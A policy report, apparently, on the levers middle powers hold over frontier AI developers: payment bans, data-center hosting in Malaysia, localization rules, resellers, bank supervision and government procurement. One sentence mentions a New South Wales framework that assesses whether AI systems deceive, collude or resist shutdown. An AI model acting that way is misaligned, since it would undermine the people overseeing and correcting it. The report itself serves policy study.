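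If a foreign company doesn't cooperate, Indonesia's main threat is again to block its service. MUC's *Government to Block Access to Non-Compliant Foreign Digital Platforms* describes a plan for the finance ministry to ask the communications ministry to do this.

Indonesia is also building a system that doesn't need the foreign company's cooperation. PwC's *VAT collection procedures for cross-border digital transactions* explains the rules, which took effect in July 2026. When an Indonesian pays for a foreign digital service, the bank or wallet sends the amount and the seller's name and country to a central operator. The operator has a day to confirm whether the purchase is taxable, and if it is, the bank collects the tax. The system skips sales on which an appointed foreign company already collects VAT, so it should cover direct purchases from OpenAI unless Indonesia has appointed another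 OpenAI company.

PT Jalin, a payments company owned by two state enterprises, operates Indonesia's system for collecting VAT on cross-border digital transactions, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Presidential Regulation Sets Up VAT Collection System for Cross-Border Digital Transactions*. The system can't block payments as designed, because it works on a timescale of a day, which is far too long to decide on a card purchase. But PT Jalin will learn which foreign companies Indonesians pay and how much, and a government would need a similar list of sellers to order a payment ban. Before threatening a ban, the government could also use the data to estimate how much a developer would lose.

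The system still has large gaps. Only five banks and one financial technology company had connected to it by mid-November 2026, according to Simamora's *Baru 5 Bank dan 1 Fintech Terintegrasi Sistem Pemungut PPN Digital* (2026). Residents may also object to the monitoring, because banks must send PT Jalin data on domestic transfers too, to help it identify foreign purchases. The tax authority has already had to explain that it won't tax every bank transfer, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Tegaskan Tak Semua Transfer Bank Dikenai Pajak Digital* (2026).

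India likewise requires foreign companies to register and charge its 18 percent sales tax when they sell online services to Indian consumers. A government that blocks a service also loses the tax on its sales, but this is not much money. Indonesia, for example, would collect $1.1 million in VAT on monthly sales of $10 million.

### How much money is at stake

AI companies rarely publish revenue by country, so any estimate has to start from user numbers and prices, or from tax receipts.

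ChatGPT has a huge number of users in India, but they pay very little. OpenAI calls India its second-largest market, according to Mondal's *OpenAI launches “ChatGPT Go” in India at Rs 399; enables UPI payments*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. The research firm Appfigures estimated that the phone app earned only about $3.6 million there in 90 days in mid-2025, just before OpenAI introduced the cheaper Go plan at 399 rupees a month. OpenAI gave new Go users in India a free year starting November 4, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025).

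The first of those free years ended last month, so OpenAI may soon have much more to lose in India. If 5 percent of its 100 million weekly users there paid 399 rupees a month, OpenAI would take in about 2 billion rupees (a little over $20 million) a month before taxes and fees. If only 1 percent paid, it would take in about $4 million.

Brazil probably has fewer users than India, but each subscriber pays more. OpenAI said in August 2025 that Brazil was one of its three largest countries by weekly use and that Brazilians sent 140 million messages a day. ChatGPT Go started in Brazil at about R$40 a month, so every million subscribers would bring in about $8 million a month, nearly twice as much as in India.

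Indonesia's tax receipts give a rough ceiling on AI companies' sales there. Foreign digital companies had paid 46.36 trillion rupiah in VAT by the end of October 2026 (Ariesta, 2026, *Penerimaan Pajak Ekonomi Digital Tembus Rp60,1 Triliun hingga Oktober 2026*). The yearly totals in Direktorat Jenderal Pajak's *PAJAK DIGITAL TEMBUS RP50,51 TRILIUN, PPN PMSE DAN SIPP JADI PENOPANG UTAMA* (2026) imply that about 10.7 trillion of this was paid in 2026. At a rate of 11 percent, the companies must have sold about 97 trillion rupiah of services in those ten months, or around $540 million a month. If AI made up 2 percent of these services, which range from films to cloud computing, all AI companies together would earn about $11 million a month from them.

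These estimates are very uncertain, and they leave out some business contracts. But they suggest that a few months without consumer payments in one of these countries would cost a developer tens of millions of dollars at most. That loss might persuade the developer to add an age check, but probably not to delay a model worldwide.

### Who could still pay

A payment ban does not directly affect people who use a chatbot for free. The developer could still earn money from them through advertising, which OpenAI began testing in the United States in early 2026. A government could stop local advertisers from paying the developer, but not advertisers that buy from abroad. When a phone company includes an AI plan in its contracts, the user makes no separate payment that a bank could block.

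Someone with a bank account in another country can pay with a card from that account, and someone without one can have a relative abroad pay. These workarounds are easy for migrants and wealthy people but not for most others. App-store subscribers can keep paying until the government separately orders Apple and Google to block the payments.

Most businesses have fewer ways around a ban than individuals do, because their banks can see whom they pay. An employee might pay for a $20 subscription with a foreign card, but a company can hardly pay a $50,000 monthly bill that way. OpenAI sells API credits only in US dollars, so an Indian or Brazilian business has to make a foreign payment, which its bank can easily notice. Multinational companies are the main exception. A bank headquartered in Singapore can sign one contract there and give its Indonesian staff access, so no payment to the developer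 leaves Indonesia. Some employees at other companies would probably switch to free personal accounts, which may protect company data less well.

In the earlier hypothetical country, an AI company earned $10 million a month, $8 million of it from businesses. Suppose a quarter of the business revenue comes from contracts signed abroad and half of the consumer revenue goes through app stores. An order to local banks would stop $6 million a month from businesses and $1 million a month from consumers, or $21 million over three months. Blocking the company's service for three months would cost it $24 million, only slightly more.

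The payment ban may be the more believable threat, because free users would keep the chatbot and have less reason to protest. If the company saw a 60 percent chance of a payment ban and a 50 percent chance of a network block, the ban would have the larger expected cost, $12.6 million against $12 million. If businesses paid only $2 million of the $10 million and nothing else changed, the ban, if imposed, would cost the company $16.5 million, because half of the much larger consumer revenue would still arrive through Apple and Google.

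## Does hosting data centers give a state control over the models they run?

A state that hosts a data center can decide whether a company may build it, how much power and water it gets, and who may enter, but it has far less control over which models run there, for whom, and with what safeguards. If the state closes the site, a developer can usually serve the same users from another country, as long as it has spare chips there. Malaysia is a good test because its data center industry has grown very fast and serves both American and Chinese companies. Malaysia has used its powers to save water and electricity and to keep American chips from reaching China, but it doesn't appear to have used those powers to change how a model behaves.

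### What the host state controls

A data center needs land, a building permit, a grid connection and usually a lot of water, and the authorities can refuse any of them. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rejected about 30 percent of the applications submitted between June and October 2024. Most of the rejected applicants hadn't shown they would use resources sustainably, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an office that monitors East Asian economies. In late 2025 Johor banned two types of data center that can need up to 50 million liters of water a day. The Chinese operator ZData has since told Reuters that its Johor site uses only treated wastewater, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026).

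Other countries have changed data center projects in similar ways. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches the power they want to draw, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. In February 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center and required the environmental assessment to cover climate change's effects on Santiago's groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling.

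These conditions all apply to the building. Customs officers can also hold chips at the port, and inspectors can enter a site and count the servers. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a server which model it runs or what that model refuses to answer. Electricity use may help distinguish a long training run from a chatbot service that gets busier in the daytime, but it reveals little else.

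Several companies may also share control of one site. In January 2025 guidance, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, noted that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the chips, manage digital security and use the computing power. The host state can easily find the data center's owner, but the company that sets the model's safeguards may be in San Francisco and have no contract with that owner.

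Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that Malaysia had restricted new data center investments not linked to AI (Amin, 2026, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*). Charles Santiago, a former member of parliament, objected that AI data centers typically need more power and cooling than others, and asked whether the government was regulating the use of resources or just a label (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Ex-MP questions PM over govt freeze on approvals for non-AI data centres*). The restriction is also hard to enforce once a data center opens, because the owner can rent the same servers to a different customer every month.

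### Training is harder to move than inference

To train a frontier model, a developer uses very fast cables to connect tens of thousands of chips or more into a cluster, and the chips exchange results constantly for weeks or months. If the host state cuts the power, the developer loses little progress, because its software regularly saves the partly trained model and the developer can copy it abroad. But to continue training at the same speed, the developer needs another free cluster of similar size. Such clusters take years to plan and build, and their owners rarely leave them idle.

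A state that hosts a large training run could delay a model's release everywhere. A middle power can hardly do that by blocking a website or freezing a bank account. However, frontier developers mostly train their models in their home countries. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which could give the United Arab Emirates this leverage if OpenAI trains frontier models there.

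Inference is much easier to move, because each request is a separate small job and one copy of a model needs only a few servers. Developers and cloud companies keep copies in several regions, and their routing software sends each request to a region with free capacity, skipping any that stop responding. Distance hardly matters for a chatbot, because a signal takes a little over a tenth of a second to travel from São Paulo to Virginia and back, while the model may need several seconds to write its answer.

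A developer can also quickly copy a model to a region that doesn't have it yet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Finding chips to run it on can take much longer. If a developer loses access to one region while all the others are busy, it may have to slow its service or lower its usage limits.

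### Whose orders does the operator follow?

The host state can give orders to the company that runs the data center, but that company is often American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and accounting for $360 billion of investment. To find them, the researchers asked an AI search tool in 2024 whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They reviewed the results by hand and searched news and industry databases where the tool found nothing clear. Since few owners publish how many chips they have, the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

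American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they operated 27 percent, accounting for 56 percent of the value. Projects operated by domestic companies made up 11 percent of the total value. The operator is unknown for another 36 percent, so the American share of the sample's value could be from 48 to 84 percent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because a search for "sovereign" projects can miss ordinary commercial ones and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction in Johor.

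Richardson and colleagues also estimated that the United States could claim legal authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They started with the 54 percent located in the United States and added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The estimate is probably too high, because the remainder includes China, where American companies operate few data centers and the researchers found little public information.

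The United States can make such a claim because international law recognizes more than one basis for a state's authority. Malaysia has authority over a Microsoft data center in Johor under the territorial principle, because the data center is on Malaysian soil. The United States also has authority over Microsoft's conduct there under the nationality principle, because Microsoft is an American company.

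In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't cover data in Ireland. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it.

If Malaysia and the United States give Microsoft contradictory orders, Malaysia can enforce its own by sending police or cutting off the electricity. The United States can order the engineers in Washington state, who control the software, to shut the service down remotely. Neither government can easily keep the service running against the other's wishes. Malaysia could seize the servers, but it would probably lack the encryption keys and staff to operate them. Microsoft will probably obey the government that can harm it more, which is usually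 the United States, where it has its executives and most of its business.

### Malaysia and American chips

Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020. From 2019 to 2022, Singapore stopped approving large new data centers because they used too much of its land, water and electricity. Companies built across the border in Johor instead, and by 2024 Johor had around 80 percent of Malaysia's operating capacity. Gulf Times reports that Singapore's ban brought Johor $35 billion in investment from companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba.

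The Chinese investors mattered to Washington because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies reportedly responded by renting computing power in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspected that traders were shipping chips to China through Malaysia. In early July 2025, news outlets reported that the United States was considering limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia announced its own controls (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

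Malaysia's trade ministry said that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit. It relied on Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that aren't on Malaysia's list of controlled items. According to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025), people must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the section concerns goods that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, so it is poorly suited to stopping a sale to an online retailer.

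The ministry called the permit a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its regular control list. A year later it was still using Section 12. In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the permit requirement, and the WTO (2026) entry describes the chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

The permit applies only when a chip crosses the border, so it doesn't cover a company in China using a chip in Johor over the internet. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, had operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for Alibaba. The ministry said it had routinely visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied. These visits can confirm that the chips are still in the building, but not who is using them remotely.

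The United States closed this gap itself on November 19, 2026, with a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from avoiding American restrictions through "data centers in third countries". Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the license requirement can also apply if a data center's use of the chips changes after they arrive. Data centers that already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

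Five days later, the United States put seven companies on its trade blacklist, including Speedmatrix and its Singaporean parent, Megaspeed. Malaysia's investment agency responded the same day, saying it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The advice isn't binding, but operators have a strong reason to follow it because they need American chips and could lose access to them if they help a blacklisted company.

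The episode shows that a host state can quickly get operators to reject a particular tenant. But Malaysia was supporting an American rule, and most of the pressure on the operators came from Washington. Malaysia would have to supply that pressure itself to get them to reject, say, a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice to children.

The new American rule may also weaken Malaysia's position in the long run. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States. American cloud companies will therefore expand in these countries more easily than local or Chinese competitors, and Washington will have authority over more of the data center operators.

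### What does a developer lose if the state orders a halt?

Johor issued its first stop-work order to a data center project in August 2025, after people living near the site in Iskandar Puteri complained about dirty roads, earthworks, missing fences and late-night construction. The order was based on a 1974 law on streets, drainage and buildings, according to Bernama's *Iskandar Puteri Data Centre Project Issued Stop-work Order For Violations* (2025). State official Jafni Shukor gave the contractors two weeks to meet several conditions, Free Malaysia Today's *Iskandar Puteri data centre project first in Johor to get stop-work order* (2025) reported. A video of his visit showed him talking to a ZData representative about 50 meters from houses, according to w.media's *Johor data center ordered to stop work, a first in the state* (2025).

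This order would not have affected chatbot users, because the site wasn't finished. An order to shut down a working data center would be more serious, and its effect on a developer would depend on what the site was used for.

Suppose the AI company in the earlier hypothetical country spends $4 million of its $10 million monthly revenue on computing for its users there, all at one local data center. The government closes the site for three months, and the company rents replacement servers abroad for 25 percent more. Its users keep the service, and the company pays an extra $1 million a month, or $3 million in total. A three-month network block would cost it $24 million. The company would refuse a product change that cost $5 million even if it were certain that the government would close the site.

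A site that serves customers in many countries, as the large ones in Johor do, gives the host much more leverage. If the company owns $3 billion of chips there and expects them to last five years, the chips lose $50 million of value each month, whether or not anyone uses them. A three-month closure would waste $150 million, six times the cost of the network block, and the company would also have to find other chips for its customers. A state with a small domestic market could therefore threaten a larger loss through a data center than through its telecom operators.

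The company might try to ship its chips to another country, but under the 2025 rule it could need a Malaysian permit, which Malaysia could delay or refuse. The rule wasn't meant for this, though, and using it to keep a company's property in the country would alarm other investors.

If a government shut down a data center, the loss would often fall on someone other than the model's developer. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company may be able to stop paying when they become unavailable, leaving the cloud company to bear the cost of the idle chips. The government would then be punishing a business that can't change the model. The cloud company might press the developer to give in, but it might instead move the developer's work to its servers in another country.

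### Can a state threaten the investment it wants?

Closing one data center would cost the host state fairly little at first. Most data centers create only 30 to 50 permanent jobs once they open, according to AMRO. If a 100-megawatt site running at full power paid 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power company would lose about $9 million a month in income when it closed. The larger risk is that other companies cancel their plans. In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing brought Malaysia 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment, 35.2 percent of the national total (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

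Malaysia also offers tax breaks to attract this investment. New digital infrastructure companies can get a special income tax rate of 10 or 15 percent, or a tax allowance worth 60 or 100 percent of what they spend on buildings and equipment. India went further in its February 2026 budget, offering foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centers. A company deciding whether to build in India has to trust the government to keep this promise for two decades. If India closed a data center over what a chatbot said, the promise would be worth less to every company it hopes to attract.

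However, India did attach the condition that foreign companies must serve their Indian customers through an Indian reseller. That gives the state a local company to regulate and tax without having to threaten the data center.

A state can more credibly refuse new projects when it has more applicants than it can supply. By December 2024, companies had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts for data centers in Malaysia, equal to about 40 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. In November 2026, the trade minister said that the country's 117 data centers could eventually need about 23,500 megawatts. Only 55 of these were operating, so Malaysia could turn some projects away and still have a large industry. Malaysia also raised electricity prices in July 2025, which AMRO expected to increase data centers' bills by 10 to 14 percent, but companies kept investing.

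Companies expect rules on water and electricity because other countries have them too, but a rule on how models behave would be new, and a company could avoid it by building in Thailand instead. A director at the property firm Savills told Reuters that he was already getting more inquiries about Thailand as Malaysia became stricter. Singapore's ban had a similar effect, with most of the investment it turned away going to neighboring Malaysia.

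A host government gains bargaining power once a company has built there. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign mining and oil companies. The company can demand good terms before it invests, but afterwards it can't move the mine, so the government can ask for more. This applies only partly to data centers. The building and its grid connection stay, but the chips are worth more and need replacing every few years. A company that no longer trusts the government can keep using the old chips and put the new ones somewhere else.

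### Do data localization rules help?

Some states require companies to keep residents' data in the country. Such a rule may give a state leverage over an AI developer, depending on whether it covers storage or processing.

A rule requiring companies to store residents' data in the country is cheap to follow. Brazilians were sending ChatGPT 140 million messages a day in 2025. If each message and its answer took up five kilobytes, a year of them would fill about 256 terabytes. Storing that in Brazil at 4 cents per gigabyte per month would cost around $10,000 a month, not counting images and files. The model could stay in Texas and retrieve the conversation history as needed. Brazil would gain a copy of its residents' conversations that its courts could try to seize, though they might need OpenAI's encryption keys to read it. American authorities could still demand the same data from OpenAI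 under the CLOUD Act.

If the developer refuses to store data locally, the state needs some other way to punish it. Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data in the country since 2015. It blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying, but only fined Facebook and Twitter small amounts for the same violation, and they continued to operate there for years. India's rule on payment data worked better because the central bank could stop card companies from taking new customers.

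A rule that the model must also process the data locally would be much harder to satisfy, because the developer would have to run a copy of the model on servers in the country. If the government closed those servers, the developer couldn't legally serve the same users from abroad. In the hypothetical country, the closure might cost the developer most of its $10 million a month instead of $1 million. The state still couldn't change the model, but it could make a much stronger threat.

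The developer may decide that serving the country isn't worthwhile. It would need enough local chips to meet peak demand because it couldn't use spare capacity elsewhere, which is expensive in a small market. It would also have to protect a copy of the model's weights, its most valuable asset, in a building that the local police can enter. It could respond by offering only an older or smaller model there, or by geoblocking the country.

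Consumers could use a VPN to get around a rule requiring local processing, as they do with network blocks, but regulators can check where banks, hospitals and government offices send their data. A state could therefore apply the rule only to these institutions. The developer would have to run the model locally or lose these customers, and the state wouldn't need to close a data center to enforce the rule.

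## Can rules on cloud resellers and business customers reach the developer?

Rules on resellers and business customers can affect a developer's contracts and where it keeps data, but they seldom change the model itself. A bank that has to satisfy its regulator will ask whoever sells it the model for audit rights, incident reports or local hosting. The seller has a reason to agree because it wants the bank's business. But the seller is often a reseller such as Microsoft, Amazon or a local firm, so the demand may never reach the developer.

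### Four ways to buy a frontier model

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants an AI assistant to summarize loan files. It can buy access to a frontier model in four ways.

| Route | Who signs the contract with the bank | Who can switch off access |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The developer, usually through a company abroad | The developer |
| Through a large cloud platform | The cloud company, often through a local subsidiary | The cloud company, or the developer by withdrawing the model |
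| Through a local reseller | The reseller, though the bank usually accepts the developer's terms too | The developer, and the reseller if it manages the accounts |
| Inside another product | The product's maker | The maker, its cloud company or the developer |

If the bank buys directly from the developer, the bank may be the only company the state can give orders to. If it buys through a cloud platform, the state has a second company to give orders to. Amazon's cloud customers in India and Brazil, for example, sign with Amazon's subsidiaries there, which bill them locally. Amazon runs its own copies of the models on its Bedrock service and doesn't show customers' prompts to the models' developers. It can therefore answer a regulator's questions about storage and access by itself, but it can't explain how Anthropic trained Claude.

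A cloud contract doesn't protect the bank from the developer's home government either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers abroad had no contractual remedy when the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Local resellers mainly handle sales, invoices and support. Samsung SDS, a South Korean technology company, agreed in December 2025 to resell ChatGPT's business version in the country. South Korea could order Samsung SDS to stop selling it, but OpenAI still runs the service.

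The last route is the hardest for a regulator to trace. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a bank using it may not know which one wrote a particular summary. A product's maker can also quickly replace one model with another. A state that wanted to punish one developer could order the maker to switch to another developer's model, and the bank would keep its assistant.

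A restriction on one route is also easier to avoid when other routes exist. Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to use Claude, but Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly got access through overseas companies and cloud services. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, reports that Anthropic responded by trying harder to detect such use.

### Telecom operators as resellers

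India's two largest telecom operators give away AI subscriptions with their phone plans. In July 2025, Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, which normally cost 17,000 rupees. In October, Jio and Google announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes Gemini, for customers with unlimited 5G plans. Google valued the offer at 35,100 rupees.

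A Jio customer claims the Gemini subscription in Jio's app and then uses it through a Google account. Jio doesn't see the customer's questions and can't change Gemini's answers. It can stop handing out subscriptions, but only Google can end one that a customer has already activated.

India has previously stopped a foreign company's service by regulating telecom operators. Facebook's Free Basics gave customers of one operator, Reliance Communications, free access to selected websites, including Facebook. In February 2016, India's telecom regulator barred operators from charging different prices for data depending on what the customer viewed. Facebook ended Free Basics in India within days, although the rule applied only to operators.

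But Free Basics needed an operator to carry its data for free, whereas anyone in India can open Gemini's website. If the regulator stopped Jio's offer, Google would lose a way of finding new customers but keep its existing ones. The 2016 rule probably doesn't cover the AI offers anyway, because customers pay the same for data whichever service they use. The regulator might try to make operators check the safety of any AI service they distribute, but an operator could object that a chatbot subscription isn't a telecom service.

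The threat would probably worry Perplexity more than Google. Google has its own large business in India and can promote Gemini on most of the country's phones, while Perplexity had no comparable way to reach hundreds of millions of Indians. But Perplexity builds much of its search product on other companies' models, so an order to Airtel would hurt Perplexity while hardly affecting the companies that trained those models.

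### China's action against small resellers

China has frontier developers of its own, but its recent campaign against unauthorized resellers is a useful comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China, so many people there use "relay stations". These services offer many developers' APIs in one place and accept Chinese payment methods, according to 央视新闻's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service.

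*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes how illegal resellers work. An operator registers or buys ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in bulk, connects to them through a server abroad, and sells the combined capacity as an API. One operator said he had shared a single account among dozens of people in a day. He put the cost of starting up at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), which is also part of the attraction. Free software handles the billing and user accounts.

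In May 2026 an operator in Shanghai, known online as Guapi, announced that he was closing his business. Police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and he said he couldn't refund his customers. Some other operators quickly shut down. On June 8 the Ministry of State Security warned that some relay stations had no license, sold users' data, substituted cheaper models for the advertised ones, or sent data abroad without the required security assessment. Some suppliers then began asking resellers for an internet business license, which requires a registered company with at least 1 million yuan in capital. By August 18, 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦* was describing ordinary operators who had been detained or had deleted their social media accounts overnight, while celebrities invested in the business.

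The police could close individual relay stations quickly because the operators lived in China and had no money for a long court case, but new stations were cheap to open. In September, *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reported that thousands of relay servers were still helping people hide their location from American AI companies. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models.

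The campaign put no pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, which had been trying to stop the same trade. A middle power would usually deal with authorized resellers, which are fewer, easier to find and more valuable to the developer. Closing one would cost the developer sales, although the developer could take over the contracts or appoint another reseller.

### What a bank has to ask of its supplier

Banks already answer to a regulator that can inspect them and restrict their business, and most have to buy their AI from other companies. Herald Business reports a survey of financial firms in which only 10 percent of those using AI had developed their own models (*Fintech Industry Association holds first 'AI financial regulation' forum*). A third of the firms that depended on outside suppliers relied on them for every core component, including the cloud servers, the model and the data.

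South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) issued new AI guidelines for such firms in June 2026. They contain seven principles, including that executives must take responsibility for AI, a human supervisor must have the final say over its decisions, and firms must use credible data and models. A bank that didn't build its model can judge whether the model and its data are credible only with information from the supplier, so it has to ask for test results, documentation and notice of changes.

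The guidelines are not binding, however. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026) calls them self-regulatory and recommends that each firm apply them at its own discretion. The guidelines also call for firms to report immediately any AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, but Schwab and colleagues found no penalty for failing to report. On December 5, 임 (2026), in *금융지주 AI 활용 확대⋯금융연 "이사회 중심 위험 감독체계 구축해야*, reported that the guidelines and an accompanying risk framework still only recommended that boards check their firms' AI controls. Banks may follow the guidelines anyway, since the same regulator will inspect them again.

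South Korea's network separation rule requires financial firms to keep their internal systems apart from outside networks, so a bank needs an exemption to connect its loan files to a model on OpenAI's servers. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) can attach conditions to an exemption. This gives the FSC a say over whether a bank uses a frontier model and how it connects to it.

The FSC is now loosening that rule because it wants banks to use AI. Libatique reports in *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* that 49 large institutions became eligible in 2026 to use advanced models and cloud tools for cybersecurity. On December 1 the FSC announced that it would try to lift the rule entirely for firms with very strong security, according to 도 (2026) in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*.

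Contracts may achieve some of the rule's aims. Another South Korean regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service, has written guidelines on outside suppliers. Under these guidelines, boards must decide the most important questions about suppliers, and firms must identify the riskiest suppliers and manage each contract from start to finish (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Fintech 2026*). Industry associations were due to put the guidelines into their own model rules after November (이, 2026, *외부 IT 장애가 금융위기로"···금감원, 제3자 IT리스크 관리 강화*). Again, these are self-regulatory standards, not law.

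India's binding rules on outsourcing show more clearly how a bank's duty becomes a demand on its supplier. Under rules the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) adopted in 2023, a bank must report a cyber incident at an important IT supplier within six hours of the supplier detecting it. The bank can meet that deadline only if the supplier tells it quickly, so it might write a two-hour limit into the contract. The contract must also let the bank and the RBI inspect the supplier.

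If the bank rents Claude through Amazon, Amazon can make these promises about its own servers. But it can promise quick notice of an incident inside Anthropic only if Anthropic has promised the same to Amazon. The promise can get weaker with each additional company between the bank and the developer. The RBI's rules also exclude software that a bank buys by subscription, so a bank could argue that the rules don't cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts. A model the bank builds into its systems through a cloud platform would probably be covered.

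The European Union goes further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks to have audit rights and an exit plan when they depend on an outside technology supplier for an important function. The act also lets EU authorities supervise the most critical suppliers directly. If a supplier withholds information, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the supplier. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft because of their cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

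Most of these duties apply to familiar failures, such as data leaks or outages. If a model gave thousands of customers bad loan advice without leaking data or going offline, the RBI's six-hour deadline wouldn't apply. Schwab and colleagues find the same weakness in rules on AI in other supervised industries.

Some duties never reach the developer because the business customer can meet them alone. After Chile's consumer agency recommended more openness about AI, chatbots on the country's shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. To do this, the shops only had to change their own websites.

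Hospitals, like banks, can pass demands on to their suppliers. French law lets them store patients' records with an outside company only if that company has a certificate for health data, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all obtained. The certificate covers how a host protects the records, not whether a model gives good medical advice. Singapore's health authorities have looked more closely at the models, but Schwab and colleagues classify the relevant provisions as unenforceable.

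### What have suppliers changed?

The clearest changes concern hosting. In May 2025, OpenAI began letting business customers in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea store their data in their own country, saying this would help them meet local requirements. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would offer to process Copilot requests inside 15 countries, including India and Malaysia, citing the needs of governments and regulated industries. Microsoft's change goes further because it covers processing as well as storage. The developer does not need to train a different model to offer these local options.

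It's hard to say how much of this any one rule caused. Companies also want local storage because their own customers ask for it or because they distrust American law. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default in March 2023, before most governments had written any AI rules for banks. It probably did so more because businesses refused to share their secrets than because of regulation. Individual contracts are usually confidential, so a large bank may have won concessions that outsiders can't see.

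Rules for customers can also weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI and Microsoft normally keep some business customers' questions for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but approved customers can have this storage switched off. Banks and hospitals have good reason to ask for this because they must protect confidential records. The developer then has less evidence if someone uses the model for fraud. A regulator that wants both confidentiality and a record of incidents would probably have to make the customer keep the logs itself.

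### The government as a customer

A government has the most direct leverage over an AI company when it buys from that company. It can write its demands into the contract without passing a new law, even if the company has no local subsidiary, and it can refuse to pay if the company doesn't meet them.

Under Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, ministries use check sheets when they buy a system. The system must be verified before its release and after a major model update, and suppliers must report incidents. Schwab and colleagues note that the guideline isn't law and that its requirements bind only companies that want to sell to the government. A Japanese expert told them that companies nevertheless take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

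Government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must use a 2026 assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can deceive people, collude with other systems or resist being shut down. An agency can hardly assess this without the developer's test results, so it has a reason to demand them. But an agency without its own testers may have to accept whatever the developer sends.

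Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, has made binding rules for those that buy AI. A 2025 resolution requires audits of the impact assessments for court AI and a report within 72 hours when generative AI causes an adverse event. It also forbids suppliers from training on data that courts enter without express permission to do so. A developer whose business contracts already rule out such training can easily accept that condition.

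Brazil's government also owns a reseller, the technology company Serpro, which sells cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to public bodies. Buying through one company lets the government negotiate one set of conditions for many agencies and stop new orders for all of them if a supplier breaks those conditions.

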